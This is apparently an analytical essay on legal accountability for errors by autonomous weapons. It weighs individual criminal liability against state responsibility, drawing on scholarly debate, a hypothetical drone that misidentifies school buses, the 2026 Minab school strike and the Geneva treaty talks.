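Heller replies that human soldiers leave the same gap. A soldier who destroys a vehicle, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, is not guilty if it turns out to be an ambulance. A soldier who shoots a child after mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade is not guilty either, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A normally reliable missile can also malfunction and kill civilians without anyone being guilty. Accountability is therefore a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they produce more such errors than soldiers do, and Heller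 expects them eventually to produce fewer.

This is a strong argument against a ban, but it supports only part of Trumbull's case. Heller admits that there will be an accountability gap when a weapon errs in a way no human thought possible, but he argues that the gap is not new. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, likewise describes an accountability gap as built into the law of armed conflict. Heller does not name Trumbull in his discussion of accountability, but both think the humans behind the weapon are the ones who should be judged.

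The Harvard National Security Journal, which had published the article, ran Bo's reply in 2025. She accepts that an accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She argues that prosecutions for unlawful attacks are rare partly because the law focuses mainly on intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to pursue cases of unintended harm. No court has yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

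She also rejects the comparison between human and machine error. Armies mostly use humans and machines together, and nobody has good statistics on how often humans choose the wrong target. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets for humans to approve. One source told +972 Magazine that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. If such a strike kills the wrong man, it makes little sense to count the error as purely human or purely mechanical.

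The objection weakens Heller's forecast more than his legal point, since an honest mistake is a defence whether or not software contributed to it. Autonomous weapons may even leave a smaller accountability gap than soldiers do, because the error rate of Trumbull's drone is known, whereas an army rarely knows how often its riflemen mistake buses for armoured vehicles. If the court accepts recklessness as enough for conviction, a commander who has seen that error rate cannot claim that the mistake was a surprise.

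Bo predicts that the mental element for unlawful attacks will shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, and that more cases will concern a failure to supervise. Her prediction resembles Trumbull's proposal, though she does not name him. She also warns against convicting the wrong person. After some air accidents, pilots took the blame even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. Rules written mainly for commanders could similarly put the blame on the officer who launched the weapon, because that officer is much easier to find than whoever mislabelled its training data.

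*Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (Vuletić, 2025) goes further and proposes a crime of negligent deployment of autonomous weapons. Courts could use it to convict the commander who never opened the test report. It could also apply to the tester who forgot school buses, if legislators defined deployment broadly enough. But it would let courts punish people who did not know they were taking a risk, which most of the law of war crimes avoids. And no one could be convicted of it if a weapon killed civilians after everyone involved had taken proper care.

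## What does state responsibility add, and does it close the gap?

A state can be held responsible for an unlawful attack even when no court could convict anyone who took part in it. According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull suggests that putting more emphasis on state rather than individual responsibility could help prevent an accountability gap. His argument needs this support because negligence is rarely a war crime and the distributed knowledge problem makes it hard to show what any one person knew.

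### How a state becomes responsible

The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

The acts of armed forces are easy to attribute to the state. A commander is an organ of the state, so the commander's acts count as the state's own, even if they exceed the commander's authority or violate orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I likewise makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. The state is also responsible for the acts of the intelligence officer who supplies a wrong location and the government engineer who tests the drone. The work of an engineer at a private company is attributable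 to the state only in special cases, such as when the company acts under the state's direction or control. Even when that work is not attributable, the state is responsible for its own decisions to approve and use the weapon.

This solves much of the distributed knowledge problem. A prosecutor has to find the guilty act and the guilty mind in the same person, whereas a claimant against the state only has to show that someone acting for it failed in a duty. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for SIPRI, call state responsibility a collective form of responsibility, suited to duties that many people carry out at many stages. They warn, though, that it may still be difficult to work out when and where one of those people broke a rule, and how several breaches are connected.

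The 2001 articles do not themselves require fault. Whether intent or carelessness matters depends on the rule the state is accused of breaking. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, adds that a claimant can establish responsibility without proving that the conduct caused the harm. Causation does matter for compensation, because the state has to repair only the injury its breach caused.

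A responsible state must end the breach if it is continuing, give assurances against repetition where the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation. Article 91 of the Protocol requires compensation "if the case demands". *State responsibility*, a page in the ICRC's online casebook, lists parallel rules on payment in the Hague Convention of 1907 and in customary law. These rules matter for the United States, which has joined the Hague Convention but not the Protocol.

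### Four kinds of harm

How much state responsibility adds depends on how the harm happened. The examples here use Trumbull's hypothetical drone, which mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle.

| Kind of harm | Example | War crime? | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A commander sends the drone to destroy school buses | Yes | Yes |
| Reckless | A commander who has read the test report launches it over a busy town by day | In some courts, but usually not at the International Criminal Court | Yes |
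| Negligent | A commander launches it without opening the test report | Usually not | Yes, at least of the duty to take precautions |
| Reasonable error | Everyone tests and plans with care, but the drone hits a bus for a reason nobody could have foreseen | No | Probably not, though lawyers disagree |

State responsibility matters most when someone was negligent. A war crimes court would acquit the commander who never opened the report, but the state would still owe reparation because its officer did not do everything feasible to verify the target. State responsibility also helps when a commander was reckless and the only available court requires intent and knowledge.

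Negligence during development, such as a government tester forgetting to include school buses, is less straightforward. Bo and colleagues note that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians applies to military operations in general, so it may cover the programming of a weapon. On a narrower reading, the duties of precaution begin only with the attack. The Protocol also obliges states to review new weapons, but this is the only one of the main obligations listed by Bo and colleagues that they do not regard as customary law, so it does not bind states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. A careless American test programme might then breach no rule until someone used the weapon, and by then the commander might have had good reason to trust it.

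### When everyone took reasonable care

State responsibility requires a breach, and the relevant duties are mostly duties of reasonable care. If the commander took every feasible precaution, so did the state. As Bo and colleagues note, unexpected excessive harm does not by itself break the proportionality rule. So even though the rules on state responsibility do not require a mental element, the law of armed conflict can still require one.

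The rule of distinction might be an exception, since lawyers disagree about whether a mistaken attack on civilians breaks it. Pacholska examines this through an invented case. A state protects a military base with a system that looks for armed people who come close and ignore warnings. One evening, villagers fleeing an attack approach in the dark, carrying machetes for protection, and don't respond to the light and audio warnings. In one version, the system flags them as a threat, human sentries confirm it and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without confirmation.

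Pacholska argues that in the version with the sentries, Alpha has broken no rule, provided the commander had no other feasible way to check. The AI makes no legal difference, because the result would be the same if the sentries alone had made the error. When the system fires by itself, Alpha is responsible, because the commander chose to use a system that skipped a feasible check. This conclusion depends on the sentries being there, so it does not automatically apply to a drone searching a distant road that no soldier can see.

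Pacholska acknowledges that there is only modest evidence that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule of distinction. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the UK High Court described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks, though this may have been a passing remark. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent. But the rule's text does not mention intent, whereas the Protocol expressly says that an attack on civilians must be wilful to be a grave breach. Some scholars infer that distinction is an objective rule, which a state can break by mistake.

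States often pay victims without admitting legal responsibility, and some scholars infer from this that states do not regard honest mistakes as violations. Pacholska finds the argument weak, because states also pay for obvious violations without admitting responsibility.

Either reading closes the accountability gap in a narrow sense. If a reasonable mistake breaks the rule, the state is responsible, and otherwise there was no unlawful harm for anyone to answer for. Trumbull's reasonableness standard and the position of the government he worked for both suggest that a reasonable mistake does not break the rule. The parents of a child on the bus would then have no legal claim.

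Malfunctions also complicate state responsibility. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses it, while an overlooked design fault may count against the state under its duty to review weapons. Software errors do not fit neatly into either category. A drone that misidentifies a bus as an armoured vehicle has not broken down in the way a jammed rudder has, and its makers chose its training data. Pacholska warns against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error.

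She also proposes that a state might answer directly for a fully autonomous weapon, which she defines as a future machine that could change its own rules of operation. The law would treat the weapon as an agent of the state, much like a soldier. She proposes this because blaming a commander when a complex, properly tested machine fails seems unfair. Her proposal is for new law, and she leaves the details to further research.

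The proposal resolves attribution, which was already easy, but makes it harder to say what counts as a breach. If violating the rule of distinction requires intent and a machine has none, the machine's own conduct could never violate the rule. If intent no longer mattered for machines, the state would be strictly liable for a weapon's errors but not for a soldier's honest mistakes.

### Paying for harm without proof of fault

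Crootof's 2016 article proposes solving the problem with a new kind of liability. States would be responsible for "war torts", which are serious violations of the law of armed conflict, whether or not any individual committed a crime. She compares autonomous weapons with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which led to modern tort law. Autonomous weapons are uniquely effective but inherently unpredictable, and she wants the states that use them to be liable for the injuries they cause.

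A war tort of this kind still requires a violation, so it might not help the victims of a reasonable error. In a 2022 article, Crootof proposes making states pay for the civilian harm they cause in war even when the attack was lawful. The parents of a child on the bus would then have a remedy without anyone having to prove carelessness, as would the victims of artillery and piloted aircraft.

Trumbull could accept such a scheme without giving up his standard, since a state can pay compensation for an accident that broke no rule. But the scheme would be new law, and he claims that existing law is adequate. Governments also have reasons to resist it. A state that fought lawfully in a crowded city could owe an enormous sum, and an enemy could increase that sum by hiding among civilians.

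### Who would make a state pay?

A duty to pay is worth little to victims if nobody can enforce it. No international court has automatic jurisdiction over every state, and Pacholska calls the Eritrea–Ethiopia commission's power to rule on such violations exceedingly rare. Bo and colleagues note that even a state that suffered no injury may invoke another's responsibility if the obligation protects a common interest. But invoking responsibility doesn't force the offending state to appear before a court.

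Immunity is an obstacle in national courts, both the state's own and those of other countries, but it only stops a court from hearing the claim. The state still has its obligation, and governments can settle the matter between themselves. The families' suit over Iran Air Flight 655 failed in the American courts, but Iran went to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. It did so without admitting liability, more than seven years after the attack. State claims can therefore succeed where private suits fail, though this one took a determined government and a court that both sides had to take seriously.

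Human Rights Watch also objects because it values personal punishment as a deterrent, and a payment from the treasury costs the officer who ordered the launch nothing. But the state, not that officer, decided how thoroughly to test the weapon and whether to give it an adjustable flight boundary, and payments could influence those choices. With the illustrative traffic used earlier, a state that paid for every bus would make about 25 fewer payments per 100 launches if it kept the drone away from schools, whether or not a court would have found the launches lawful.

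This incentive works only if states expect to pay and the sums are large enough to matter in a military budget. Rona (2026) makes a related point about the claim that machines make fewer mistakes than people in *The Iranian School Strike*, an essay for the law blog Opinio Juris. He considers self-driving cars an imperfect comparison because regulators and courts push private companies to behave responsibly, and armies face much less of that pressure.

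The two forms of responsibility can operate together, and Pacholska treats them as complementary. The danger in Trumbull's shift of emphasis is that a government might pay compensation to avoid a prosecution.

### A test case in Minab

An American strike on a school in Iran is a recent test of how a state answers for a targeting error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli air campaign, three missiles hit the compound of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, reports that at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents were killed. Other counts range from 156 to at least 175.

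The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, not an autonomous weapon, and officers had set its target coordinates. The school building had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a fence had separated it from the base for about a decade. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used that listing without checking it against current images.

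No one has established that AI caused the error. In March, investigators were examining whether AI-assisted mapping software had contributed, though officials considered this unlikely. Rona saw indications that AI had helped designate the school as a target.

Attribution is simple in this case. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, and Rona writes that the Pentagon has conceded responsibility for the bombing. The intelligence agency and Central Command are both organs of the United States, so attribution does not depend on which of them made the worse mistake.

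Orenstein thinks that failing to take all reasonable steps to verify the target would breach the duty of precaution, whatever the attackers believed. Such a failure seems likely on the reported facts, since the school was a fixed site and unclassified satellite images showed its change of use. He also considers the strike a violation of distinction on its face, but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. He sees little prospect of a war crimes conviction under the Rome Statute, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school.

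*Letter of Over 100 International Law Experts on Iran War*, which the association AALEP republished, also calls the strike a likely violation, and a possible war crime if those responsible were reckless. On the facts known so far, Minab looks like a case of negligence, where state responsibility adds the most. Orenstein describes more a failure of the system than of one person. A military lawyer who reviewed the target using the same outdated listing would not have found the mistake.

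President Trump at first said that Iran had carried out the strike, according to the experts' letter. Common Dreams' *'Mistakes Are Made'* reports that he later answered a question about it by saying "War is nasty". Amnesty International USA called for full reparation for the victims and their families, including compensation and rehabilitation. The law supports that demand if there was a breach, but the families have no obvious court in which to press it.

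Compensation would not satisfy everyone. It would leave the people responsible unnamed and unpunished, by the reasoning of Human Rights Watch's 2015 report. Bo wants to rethink criminal law so that it takes account of errors spread across people and software. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, begin by examining the available evidence to determine whether the strike violated the law of armed conflict, the question on which state responsibility depends.

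Trumbull (2026) also wrote about Minab in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, where he argues that this law is not suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. That fits his reasonableness standard, since outsiders rarely know by then what the attackers knew. According to the essay's longer title on Just Security's *Armed Conflict* page, individual accountability should not obscure state responsibility for the strikes. Six years after his article on autonomous weapons, Trumbull was still directing attention to the state, this time over an attack with a conventional missile.

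### What states have agreed

The states in the Geneva talks accept that they are responsible for what they do with autonomous weapons. In 2019 they agreed that human responsibility must cover a weapon's whole life cycle and that forces must operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command. In 2022 their expert group affirmed that a state is responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts involving these weapons. The group works by consensus, so the United States, whose Geneva mission Trumbull was then advising, accepted this wording.

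The wording largely repeats the 2001 articles, so governments conceded little by agreeing to it. It does not settle when a mistaken attack is wrongful, and many victims' claims would depend on that.

A treaty could settle the question, but none seems likely soon. The 128 parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Halfway through the conference, 98 states favoured a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The talks produced only a minimal consensus (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

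In 2020 Trumbull reported that most major military powers opposed new rules because they considered existing law sufficient. The United States accepts that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, but it interprets the rule of distinction to excuse reasonable mistakes. It also opposes the negotiations in which other states could press for a stricter rule.
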